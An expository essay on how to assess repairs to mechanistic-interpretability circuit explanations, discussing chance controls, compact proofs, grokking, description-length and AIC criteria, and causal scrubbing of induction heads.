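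Larger networks had more candidates. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. The researchers also studied a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all its circuits, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 that worked.

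These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few observations to separate the candidates. A language model allows many more prompts and interventions, but also has many more candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. They also consider accepting several explanations if each is useful for prediction and control. That is reasonable when the explanations predict the same result for every intervention anyone cares about. But someone who repairs an explanation usually wants to know which part to change next time, and explanations that place the same step in different neurons will lead them to different parts.

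High faithfulness and perfect interchange accuracy are therefore weak evidence for a repair until researchers know how many rivals would score as well.

### Comparison with chance

One way to find out is to see how well the same method does on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

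The equivalent control in interpretability uses networks with the same design but random weights. Researchers apply their whole method to each random network and count how many score at least as well as the trained one. If there are B random networks and k of them do as well, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

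Méloux and colleagues tried this on *probes*, small classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations, and found that the control removed many findings but not all. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat the randomised copies. For the locations of places, probes on the last layers of a 160-million-parameter model clearly beat probes on random versions of it, even though the random versions kept the trained model's word embeddings.

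Random networks can also yield explanations that look mechanistic. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports several acceptable explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Those networks do compute the gate somehow, so there is something to explain. It is more troubling that Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect scores from untrained language models, since those models could not do the task at all.

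For the backup head, the researchers would have to repeat their entire search in every random network. If they checked only the head with the same number, they would be comparing the best of 45 candidates with one arbitrary head. Even with the full search, the control may be too easy to beat, because a random network does not compute who has the key and none of its heads will favour the right name consistently. Random heads from the trained network are a harder control, similar to the random circuits of various sizes that Shi and colleagues compared with their circuits. The researchers would then measure how often patching a random head, with the lookup head ablated, changes the answer from Anna to Ben.

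Méloux and colleagues call the random-network test a very low bar. The test can show that a finding depends on training, but a wrong explanation of a trained network can easily pass it. To rule out a plausible rival explanation, researchers need a test on which the rival does worse.

### A dispute over group multiplication

Researchers had to find an independent test for explanations of networks that combine permutations. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to output the rearrangement that results from performing one after the other. Two teams explained these networks differently, even though each has only one hidden layer, the task has an exact mathematical description, and there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 inputs.

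Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that the network multiplies matrices. A *representation* assigns a matrix to every rearrangement so that performing two rearrangements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. According to this account, the network turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and concluded that the network sorts rearrangements into classes called *cosets*. One class, for example, contains every rearrangement that moves the object in place 5 to place 1. A neuron can detect it by adding two numbers:

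- The first rearrangement moves the object from place 5 to some place. It contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 if that is place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
- The second rearrangement brings an object to place 1 from some place. It contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 if that is place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

The sum is zero exactly when the two places match, which is when the object gets from 5 to 1. A positive sum activates the neuron, which is evidence that the object does not get from 5 to 1. Other neurons cover the negative sums and the other pairs of places, and together the neurons identify one rearrangement.

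Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions on the network. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. Since 53 is prime, this group has no smaller groups inside it from which to form useful cosets, so these networks cannot be using the coset method.

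| Change to the network | Accuracy on rearrangements | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Let neurons respond to negative sums as they do to positive ones | 100% | 99.88% |

A network that could not use cosets produced much the same results, so although the results are consistent with cosets, they barely favour the coset account over its rivals. Researchers planning an intervention can often make the same check by also running it on a network in which the proposed mechanism cannot exist.

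Wu and colleagues then looked for structure that both teams had missed. They found that the network uses small sets of vectors that the matrices only swap among themselves, as turning a tetrahedron onto itself swaps its corners. For inputs x and y and a possible answer z, one circuit computes

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · max(0, aᵀ(b − b′)).

Here ρ gives the matrix of a rearrangement, b and b′ run over the set of vectors, and a is a fixed vector. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the rearrangement that changes nothing, and the first factor is bᵀb′. This product is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but then the second factor is zero and the term disappears. The formula therefore subtracts little for the right answer and more for wrong ones. The researchers proved that for some representations, including one that networks often use for five objects, the right answer always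 scores highest.

Both earlier teams had described the individual neurons correctly but left open how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both published properties exactly when they come from such a set of vectors.

The new account also explains why networks learn one representation for five objects much more often than another with matrices of the same size, as Chughtai and co-authors had found. The smallest set of vectors contains 5 for the common representation and 10 for the rare one. A circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the common representation requires 25 neurons and the rare one 100. The frequencies with which networks learn each representation had been public since 2023, but Wu and colleagues do not mention them among the steps that led them to the circuit. If the researchers did not use these frequencies, they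 are good evidence for the new account.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the accounts more strictly, Wu and colleagues used *compact proofs*, a method that Gross and colleagues had introduced. It turns an explanation into a computer program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the real network. The program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
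2. It calculates by how much the idealised network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
3. It calculates a limit on how much the real network's logits could change that margin.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than the limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

If the margin is 5 and the differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network still gives the right answer, with a margin of at least 2. If they could reduce it by 6, we can't use the program to prove that the network gets that input right, even if it does.

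The guarantee holds however the researchers found their explanation. A wrong explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy but cannot raise it above the true accuracy. The method also addresses the problem that researchers can always add more components to an explanation. An explanation that includes the whole network leads to a program that tries every input, which gives the exact accuracy but saves no work. A good explanation lets the program skip most inputs. In the idealised network of Wu and colleagues, the margin is the same for every pair of rearrangements, so checking one pair is enough. Including the comparison with the real network, their program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all inputs.

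They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. The program based on cosets guaranteed a minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. The one based on their own explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average, with close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. They report that neither earlier explanation alone gave a useful guarantee, although they describe a program only for the coset account. Chughtai and co-authors had not explained how the neurons multiply the matrices, which leaves little on which to base a program.

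A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that they had to make worst-case assumptions wherever the coset account left details unspecified, and some may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They also wrote the programs for both explanations, and a supporter of the coset account might have written a better one for it. The near-perfect guarantees are much stronger evidence, because a badly wrong explanation would be very unlikely to produce them.

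Many of the networks with no guarantee broke a stated part of the explanation. In some, the vector a was not constant, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. Leaving out all networks with either fault raises the average guarantee to 91.7% for the remaining 55. This repair narrows the explanation's scope in the better of the two ways that Lakatos distinguished, because the condition for keeping a network comes from a step of the explanation and researchers can check it in the weights. But they identified the faults by studying the failures, so the 91.7% is not an independent test of the narrower claim. Researchers could test it independently on a second set of 100 networks if they sorted them by the condition before running the program.

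*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* shows what shorter proofs cost. For the task of finding the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof on 151 networks. Four of them give an idea of the range:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the network's separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
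| Also use the fact that attention rises with the size of the number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate most of the remaining calculations | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

Checking the paths separately takes about four million times less work than trying every input and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shorter proofs weaken it much more because the explanation isn't quite true of the network, and the program has to allow for the worst case wherever the two differ. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

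These worst-case assumptions are the main obstacle to using the method on large models. If each of ten successive steps could at most triple an error, the program would have to allow for an error about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times as large, even if errors mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues had this problem with a transformer that has a single attention head. Their proof worked when they approximated an important matrix as a whole, but when they approximated the smaller matrices that make it up, the limit on the error became so much larger than the actual error that the guarantee was worthless.

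Compact proofs can in principle evaluate any causal explanation of a network, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says, but a proof also needs an exact definition of a correct output. That definition exists for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but not for most of what a language model writes. For now, someone repairing a circuit in a language model can borrow only the idea behind step 1, that an explanation too vague to build a replacement from is also too vague for a strict test.

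### Predictions made before training

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) contains the strictest tests so far of ideas about these networks. *Grokking* is the sudden improvement of some networks on new examples long after they have memorised their training examples. Every network trained on pairs of rearrangements of five objects memorised its training pairs within 390 steps, but the median network took 64,050 steps to do well on the other pairs. Jeong and colleagues proposed that during the delay the network searches for a particular subspace for its embeddings. This subspace has 16 of the 120 available dimensions, and the researchers can calculate it from the multiplication table before training begins.

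Their experiments include comparisons with chance and with rival formulas. When they restricted the embeddings to the calculated subspace, the median delay fell from 64,050 steps to 150. Starting a network closer to the subspace also shortened the delay, while starting it closer to a random subspace of the same size had no clear effect. They had registered five possible formulas for how the delay depends on the starting point. With constants fitted only to networks that started closer, their preferred formula predicted a median delay of 63,158 steps for ordinary networks, which is 1.4% off, while the other four missed by 29% or more.

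Jeong and colleagues report another result that, as they acknowledge, confirms their calculation of a limit on accuracy but not the search. When they kept the embeddings out of the calculated subspace, the networks stopped improving close to the accuracy that the researchers had calculated in advance, in 163 configurations. In one case they calculated that a network would get 149 of 8,640 test pairs right, and all ten networks got exactly 149. The restriction removes information that the network needs, so no network could do better, whether or not it searches for anything. The result of McCann's replacement test did not depend on the explanation either.

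Some results fit the hypothesis less well. Eight of the twenty ordinary networks ended with only 33% to 58% of their embeddings (measured by squared size) in the subspace and still answered perfectly. The exponent in the preferred formula was 3.2 for one set of networks and 4.4 for another, so the evidence supports the general shape of the relationship better than the specific numbers.

The calculation also allows two equally small subspaces, and all twenty networks used the same one. Jeong and colleagues don't know why. The neuron counts of Wu and colleagues may explain this, since the two subspaces seem to correspond to the representations that need 25 and 100 neurons, and the networks used the one that needs 25. This explanation comes after the fact, so it needs its own test, perhaps on a group where nobody has yet checked whether networks use the subspace that needs fewer neurons.

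Starting in the right subspace had the same effect in eleven other groups and in transformers with up to twelve layers. However, the subspace is undefined for tasks without this kind of algebraic structure, which include nearly everything a language model does.

### Testing on the same network

Most repairs to circuit explanations in language models have to be tested on the same network that prompted the repair. A sceptic could say that no such test is fully independent, because the counterexample, the repair and the test result all depend on the same weights.

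A hypothesis can fail a test even when the test result and the earlier observation have the same cause. The deviations of Uranus and the later sighting of Neptune both depended on the same planet, but astronomers could have looked and found no planet there. Similarly, the weights that produced the 3.7 also determine what the network does with "Anna, unlike Ben, has the key", but the repair can still fail on that sentence as long as the researchers don't know the answer and have not used it.

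The sceptic is right that earlier results can influence both a repair and the test meant to check it. After running hundreds of ablations on GPT-2 small, a researcher cannot list every result that influenced a repair, and may choose a test because it feels likely to succeed. A colleague who has not worked on the circuit can help by choosing the rival explanation and writing the test prompts.

The sceptic is also right that testing ten thousand prompts on one network gives evidence only about that network. If Wu and colleagues had studied only a network for which their proof worked, they could have confirmed their explanation in every way and still been wrong about nearly half of the others. Equally, failures in other networks did not weaken the guarantee for a network where the proof worked.

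The record of a repair should therefore state whether the repair applies to one network or to all networks trained in a certain way. Testing a claim about GPT-2 small alone requires methods with different sources of error, as retrained copies can only show how typical GPT-2 small is. If the claim covers a class of networks, researchers need to test it on networks they had not examined when they made the repair.

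## Putting a number on how ad hoc a repair is

Independent tests take time, and an assessor may have to choose between several repairs before anyone has tested them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) contains two formulas that could help. They belong to the *Explanatory Virtues Framework*, a list of properties drawn from the philosophy of science that Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard as signs that an explanation is true. When choosing between explanations, they give most weight to simplicity, success with new data, and being hard to vary.

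### Schindler's view as a formula

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn Schindler's view, that ad hoc hypotheses lack good reasons from the theory or background knowledge, into a score. Suppose researchers add a hypothesis H to an explanation E to account for an awkward result, and let B be their background knowledge. Then

Adhoc = P(H) − P(H | E, B),

where P(H | E, B) is the probability of H for someone who accepts E and B. A higher score means a more ad hoc hypothesis.

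In the invented network, H might say that a certain head takes over when researchers ablate the lookup head. Suppose any given head has a 2% chance of being such a backup. The score then depends on what else the researchers know about the head:

| What they know | P(H) | P(H given E, B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights copy names | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.28 |
| Nothing relevant | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
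| It attends almost only to full stops | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

The middle row is the standard case of an ad hoc repair. The researchers need a backup head, so they pick one without any evidence that it acts as a backup. This repair should score high, but it scores zero because accepting the explanation doesn't change the repair's probability. The same is true of every patch unrelated to the explanation.

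Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the mistake when they put their condition into symbols. They say that E and B must give no evidence for H, but they write this as P(H | E, B) < P(H), which means that E and B are evidence against H. "No evidence for H" would be P(H | E, B) ≤ P(H), which also allows the two probabilities to be equal.

The strict inequality does fit one of Schindler's examples. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the stars should seem to shift over the year, but sixteenth-century astronomers saw no shift. Copernicus replied that the stars were much farther away than people thought, which conflicted with the theories of the time. He was right, so even a repair that deserves a positive score may be true.

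Replacing < with ≤ would put the arbitrary head in the right category, but its score would still be lower than that of any patch with even slight evidence against it. The score also can't exceed P(H), because a probability can't be negative, so a far-fetched patch can score lower than a reasonable assumption. A patch with a probability of 0.001 scores at most 0.001, while an assumption that falls from 0.6 to 0.5 scores 0.1.

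The score also depends on whether B includes the counterexample. Suppose the result of 3.7 is ten times as likely if the arbitrary head is a backup as if it isn't. Including that result raises the head's probability from 0.02 to about 0.17, and the score becomes −0.15. The patch then looks well supported only because it explains the result the researchers introduced it to explain. Leaving the counterexample out avoids this, but then the score doesn't distinguish the arbitrary head from Neptune, which Schindler does not consider ad hoc. Without the deviations of Uranus, Newton's laws gave no reason to expect a planet in that place, so Neptune would also score about zero.

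The formula is therefore a poor guide, but the idea behind it is useful. An assessor can ask what reason there is, apart from the counterexample, to choose this head over the other 44 outside the circuit.

### Repairs made of unrelated parts

Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, argues that a hypothesis is ad hoc when its parts are unconnected. He begins with a gap in Popper's rule. Suppose someone explains lightning by saying that Zeus lights up the sky when he is angry. This is ad hoc, but it gains testable content if we add that objects near the Earth's surface fall with an acceleration of 9.81 m/s². The combined hypothesis makes a new and correct prediction, although the part about Zeus is no better than before.

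A circuit explanation can gain testable content in the same way, by adding a claim unrelated to the counterexample. The repair "An undetectable process made up for the lookup head, and the owner head ignores commas" forbids something new only because of its claim about commas. If the owner head does ignore commas, the repair passes all three questions in the working version of Popper's rule. An assessor should therefore apply those questions only to the part of a repair that accounts for the counterexample.

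Votsis calls two parts of a hypothesis disjointed if they meet three conditions: they share no content, the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the other, and together they imply no basic fact that neither implies alone. The first two conditions must also hold for everything of substance that follows from each part. His measure, *monstrousness*, is the share of all the ways of dividing the hypothesis's content in two that produce disjointed parts. The name refers to Frankenstein's monster, which was assembled from unrelated bodies.

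Nobody can calculate this for a real hypothesis, because that would require knowing the true frequencies of events. Votsis suggests checking the logical relations between the parts instead, which can be done for circuits. For example, the earlier prediction that patching the named backup head would change the answer from Anna to Ben follows only from the old explanation and the repair together. The undetectable process and the commas have no such joint consequence.

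However, monstrousness doesn't penalise long lists. Votsis notes that a list that calls each observed swan white gets the same score as the statement that all observed swans are white, if the two have the same content. We need a measure of length to favour the short rule.

### Fit minus complexity

The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation should be hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use his example of the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits the underworld. The myth is testable, but it fails because Australia has summer when Greece has winter. It is also easy to vary, since anyone could replace Demeter with another god and keep the same predictions. In the modern explanation, changing the tilt of the Earth's axis would change the predictions.

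Their measure is

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the known data and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of hv, which means that no small edit increases the value. With logarithms to base 2, both terms are in bits. One bit of fit doubles the probability of the data, and one bit of complexity is one yes-or-no choice needed to state the explanation.

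Suppose the explanation of the invented network fails on some prompts, and the researchers distinguish 256 kinds of prompt. Specifying one kind to exclude takes 8 bits, since 2⁸ = 256. If excluding it makes the known results eight times as probable, the fit improves by 3 bits. The net change is 3 − 8 = −5 bits, so the patch fails by this measure. But the researchers might also find that the failures occur whenever the lookup head attends mostly to the last object. If they chose this rule from 4,096 possible conditions, specifying it takes 12 bits, however many failures it covers.

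| Kinds of prompt that fail | Gain in fit | Cost of separate exceptions | Net | Cost of one rule | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | −5 | 12 | −9 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | −10 | 12 | −6 |
| 4 | 12 | 32 | −20 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 40 | −25 | 12 | +3 |

For a single failure, the rule is even worse than the exception. With five failures, the rule is worth adding because its 12 bits replace 40 bits of exceptions. This comparison quantifies Lakatos's preference for conditions taken from a step of the explanation over lists of excluded cases. In machine learning, the general principle is called *minimum description length*. A textbook that Votsis quotes describes ad hoc hypotheses as lists no shorter than the examples they are supposed to summarise.

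Giving a component a role can also improve an explanation's score. Specifying one of five roles for a new head takes about 2.3 bits. Without a role, the explanation assigns equal probability to both outcomes of a yes-or-no experiment on that head. A role that predicts the outcome with near certainty saves nearly 1 bit each time it is right, so three correct predictions save more bits than it takes to specify the role.

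But an explanation at a local maximum can still score well below the best one available. Suppose each exception gains 10 bits instead of 3. Researchers who add five exceptions one at a time improve the score by 2 bits at every step, and removing any one of them would lower it. If no other small edit helps, their explanation counts as hard to vary, with a total gain of 10 bits. The single rule would have gained 50 − 12 = 38 bits, but they can't reach it through small edits that each improve the score. An assessor should therefore compare a patched explanation with a rewritten one, as well as with the version before the last patch.

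The measure also has a Bayesian reading. If each bit of complexity halves an explanation's prior probability, subtracting complexity from fit is Bayes' theorem in logarithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Howson's account of why accommodation seems weaker than prediction, which relies on the same idea. Two theories are equally probable at first, but one predicts a result and the other contains a quantity that has to be adjusted to match it. If that quantity could have had 16 equally likely values, the adjusted version starts with a sixteenth of the first theory's probability. The first theory and the adjusted version both imply the result, so observing it doesn't change that ratio.

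### The language of the description

The number of bits depends on the language researchers use to describe the explanation. In a language that lists GPT-2 small's 144 heads, naming one more takes log₂ 144, or about 7.2 bits. In a language that lists its 32,491 connections, naming each one takes about 15 bits, so a head with ten relevant connections takes about 150. A repair that adds this head and improves the fit by 20 bits is worth making in the first language but not in the second.

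Theorists often define a description's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes every length by at most a fixed amount. That amount matters little for very long descriptions, but it can easily be larger than the 5-bit margin against the exception.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes part of this dependence explicit by dividing an explanation's description length into an objective part for the structure and a subjective part for understanding the components. It proves that their sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible description. But the bound can still rank two versions of an explanation in the wrong order. For example, a repair might lower the bound from 100 bits to 95 while the shortest description grows from 80 to 84.

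Counting a circuit's parts avoids having to decide how to describe them. *MechRL* (2026), for example, measures a circuit's size by its number of connections and compares circuits that are equally faithful. But this counts a head with a precise role the same as a head with none. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object to such measures because counting treats simple and complicated things alike.

Researchers can also lower the bit count of a bad patch by choosing their vocabulary after the failure. If they introduce the term "hard list" for exactly the prompts that failed, excluding hard lists might take only 2 bits, and a gain of 3 bits would justify it, but only because the other 6 bits are in the definition and go uncounted. Researchers should therefore include their vocabulary in the dated record along with the thresholds, and count the bits needed to define any term they add later.

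### Overfitting

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a needless patch should make an explanation less successful with new data, but their formula measures only fit to known data. Work on *overfitting* connects the two. A theory overfits if it matches chance features of the data used to build it. For example, a curve with enough bends can pass through every measured point and still miss the next one badly.

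The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used this idea in 1994 to explain why scientists should prefer simpler theories, and they reserved the term "ad hoc" for bad revisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they relied on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. The accuracy of a model M on new data can be estimated by

log P(data | L(M)) − k,

where L(M) is the version of the model that fits the data best, and k is now the number of adjustable parameters. This is the *Akaike Information Criterion*, or AIC.

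AIC can accept a patch that description length rejects. Because AIC uses natural logarithms, its penalty for each parameter is 1 / ln 2, or about 1.4 bits. If the exception for one kind of prompt counts as one parameter, its gain of 3 bits exceeds the penalty.

The disagreement arises because the researchers picked the best of 256 exceptions. A penalty of 1.4 bits is reasonable for a parameter they had decided to include beforehand, but not for one found by such a search. Suppose each candidate had one adjustable parameter, none corresponded to anything real, and their errors were independent and normally distributed. The best candidate would gain more than 6.5 bits about half the time. A gain of 3 bits is therefore no evidence for the exception, and 8 bits is the more sensible penalty. To set such a penalty, an assessor has to know how many alternatives the researchers tried, which can't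 be determined from the final explanation.

There are also statistical arguments against AIC. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy argue in *Bayes not Bust!* that AIC is inadequate for many problems where a measure based on message length performs well.

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) applies the idea to theories that fit already known facts. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that fitting known data is a bad method only if it fails to guard against overfitting. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. If we can compare the two theories' AIC scores, it doesn't matter that Penny predicted some of the data. If we don't know the theories or how the two scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

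A repair fitted to known data can therefore be sound if it was kept simple. Researchers who find one backup head that accounts for hundreds of existing ablation results, and give it one fixed role, have good evidence for it before they run another experiment. It would be too strict here to count only results that weren't used to make the repair. But most circuit explanations describe roles in ordinary prose, which assigns no exact probability to the data, so nobody can calculate their scores. For these explanations, an independent test is the practical way to check for overfitting.

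A repair can overfit the choice of prompts rather than the usual measurement noise, because a trained network normally gives the same logits each time it receives the same prompt. Running one prompt a hundred times therefore adds no information. Counting those runs as separate observations would turn a gain of 3 bits into 300, which could justify almost any patch.

Penalizing complexity won't help if researchers measure fit badly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method, and shows that the circuit with the better faithfulness score can perform worse on held-out prompts. In one group of pairs, tested with zero ablation, choosing by faithfulness lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. This average includes only pairs in which the circuit with the better score performed worse, so it indicates how serious the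 mistakes are but not how common.

### How existing methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use their framework to rate four methods by how well each takes the virtues into account. The ratings are their own judgments on a three-level rubric.

*Clustering* sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses a typical member to stand for each group. They consider it testable and fairly simple, but it doesn't describe causes. They rate compact proofs more favourably and give them the top mark for being hard to vary. That is plausible, because a proof has to balance the strength of the guarantee against the work of checking it. But Jaburi is a co-author of the compact proofs for networks that combine rearrangements, and an outsider might rate them lower.

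Sparse autoencoders score moderately on being hard to vary. They rebuild activations from directions called *features*, which together form the *dictionary*. Some features hardly affect what the network does, so researchers can adjust them freely to improve the reconstruction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore see an "implicit ad-hocness" in the habit of enlarging the dictionary, or allowing more active features, without a clear justification.

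A justification could be based on description length. Naming one feature in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits, so naming 50 active features takes 700. Doubling the dictionary raises this to 15 bits per feature. If the larger dictionary doesn't improve the reconstruction, it is justified only if it shortens the description, which requires 46 or fewer active features (at most 690 bits). This calculation leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself and how strongly each feature is active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead of a count of active features gives researchers a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary.

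Circuit explanations do well on falsifiability and causal detail but poorly on what the framework calls co-explanation, the ability to account for several results together. The measure of co-explanation compares the probability an explanation gives to all the results jointly with the product of their separate probabilities. If an explanation gives each of two results a probability of 1/4 and implies that they occur together, the joint probability is 1/4 instead of 1/16, a gain of 2 bits. Two unrelated patches, one for each result, gain nothing, so the measure captures some of Lakatos's complaint about patches with no unifying idea. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, circuit researchers usually study one circuit at a time and give no special credit to explanations that share components. They point to induction heads, which models reuse in many tasks, as a component that can explain several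 behaviours.

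## Worked case: four repairs to an account of induction heads

Induction heads have one of the best-known circuit explanations. In 2022 researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it on a small language model and found that it accounted for about a third of what the heads contribute. The researchers then revised the explanation four times and published the score of every version, so an assessor can judge each repair separately.

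### The textbook account

An induction head continues patterns that have already appeared in the text. Suppose a model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When a text that contains the name reaches "urs" again, an induction head raises the logit of "ley". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads that does this:

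1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "ley" records that "urs" came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, works at the second "urs". It looks for a position with that record, finds "ley" and copies it to the output.

An attention head compares the current position's query with the key at each position it can attend to. The better the match, the more of that position's value the head copies. In the textbook account, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the tokens, and its keys come only from the previous-token head.

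Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences, so we can call a head an induction head without knowing how it works. The Redwood network has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The researchers used attention patterns to pick out two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing* resamples everything that an explanation calls irrelevant and measures how much of the network's performance survives. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, derive two kinds of replacement from an explanation. In the invented network, they would work like this:

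- The question head is supposed to carry only the object in question, so its output on a prompt about the key can come from any other prompt about the key.
- The 45 heads outside the circuit are supposed to be irrelevant, so their outputs can come from any prompt at all.

If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before even when researchers make all the permitted replacements at once. One of the method's developers, in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), suggested treating this as a strong prediction to compare with the truth. The more of the network an explanation treats as irrelevant, the more replacements it permits and the greater its risk of failing the test. An explanation that treats everything as relevant permits no replacements, so it scores 100% for any network.

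The induction study mainly used the second kind of replacement. It measured loss, which is lower when the network gives the actual next token a higher probability. The researchers selected tokens after which repetition tends to help prediction, and the average loss there was 0.160. When the induction heads ran on an unrelated text instead, it rose to 0.213. If L is the loss after the replacements, an explanation scores

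(0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160).

The textbook account scored 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. When the researchers described the experiment to some of the people behind the induction-heads paper, those people guessed the result roughly correctly, so they had not thought the simple account was complete.

### The four repairs

The table shows how much of the difference remained when the researchers tested each part of an account separately and when they tested all parts together.

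| Account | What the induction heads may use from the real text | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Tokens for queries and values, the previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Average attention | Also what the first-layer heads add if their attention patterns come from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Three tokens | Also the last three tokens, instead of one, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
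| Exempt heads | Also everything that four first-layer heads compute for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Current token | As with three tokens, but three of those heads act on the queries as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The average-attention repair came from the attention patterns, which show many first-layer heads attending partly to the current token. This changes the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads may have learned to use the changed version. The three-token repair came from the idea that induction heads respond more strongly when two tokens match than when one does. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match.

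The exempt heads are the previous-token head and three heads that often attend to every copy of the current token, such as each "Democratic" in an article. These copies contain the same information, so attending to all of them has the same effect as attending to the current token alone. The current-token repair turns this observation into a claim.

For every account, the score for all parts together is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the textbook account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or about 0.36. The joint score therefore adds little information beyond the separate scores, and the textbook account fails mainly because of its claim about queries.

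### Judging the repairs

The average-attention, three-token and exempt-heads repairs raise the score largely by treating less of the network as irrelevant. In the form the researchers tested, none of them forbids anything that the previous version allowed, so they fail on the first of the three questions. This doesn't justify going back to the textbook account, which claimed too much, so any correct replacement had to allow more.

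The reasons given for the repairs sometimes imply more than the tested versions do. The reason for the three-token repair is that induction heads respond more strongly to longer matches. If the repair includes this reason, a network that ignores match length would refute it, although the textbook account allows such a network. The repair then passes the first question but not the second, because the experiment shows only that the extra tokens matter somehow. The researchers had also tried different sets of positions and chosen the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect, so the 76% can't be independent evidence for the number three.

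The idea behind it did have independent support. The researchers credit earlier work with suggesting fuzzy matching on several tokens, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had already noted that an induction head could match more than the preceding token. The attention patterns are separate evidence for the average-attention repair, because the researchers could see from them, without measuring any loss, that heads attend to their own position. Neither repair is ad hoc in Schindler's sense.

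The exempt-heads repair scores best but makes the weakest claim. It lets four of the eight first-layer heads use the whole text in any way, so nothing those heads do could contradict it. The researchers were also dissatisfied with how little it specified.

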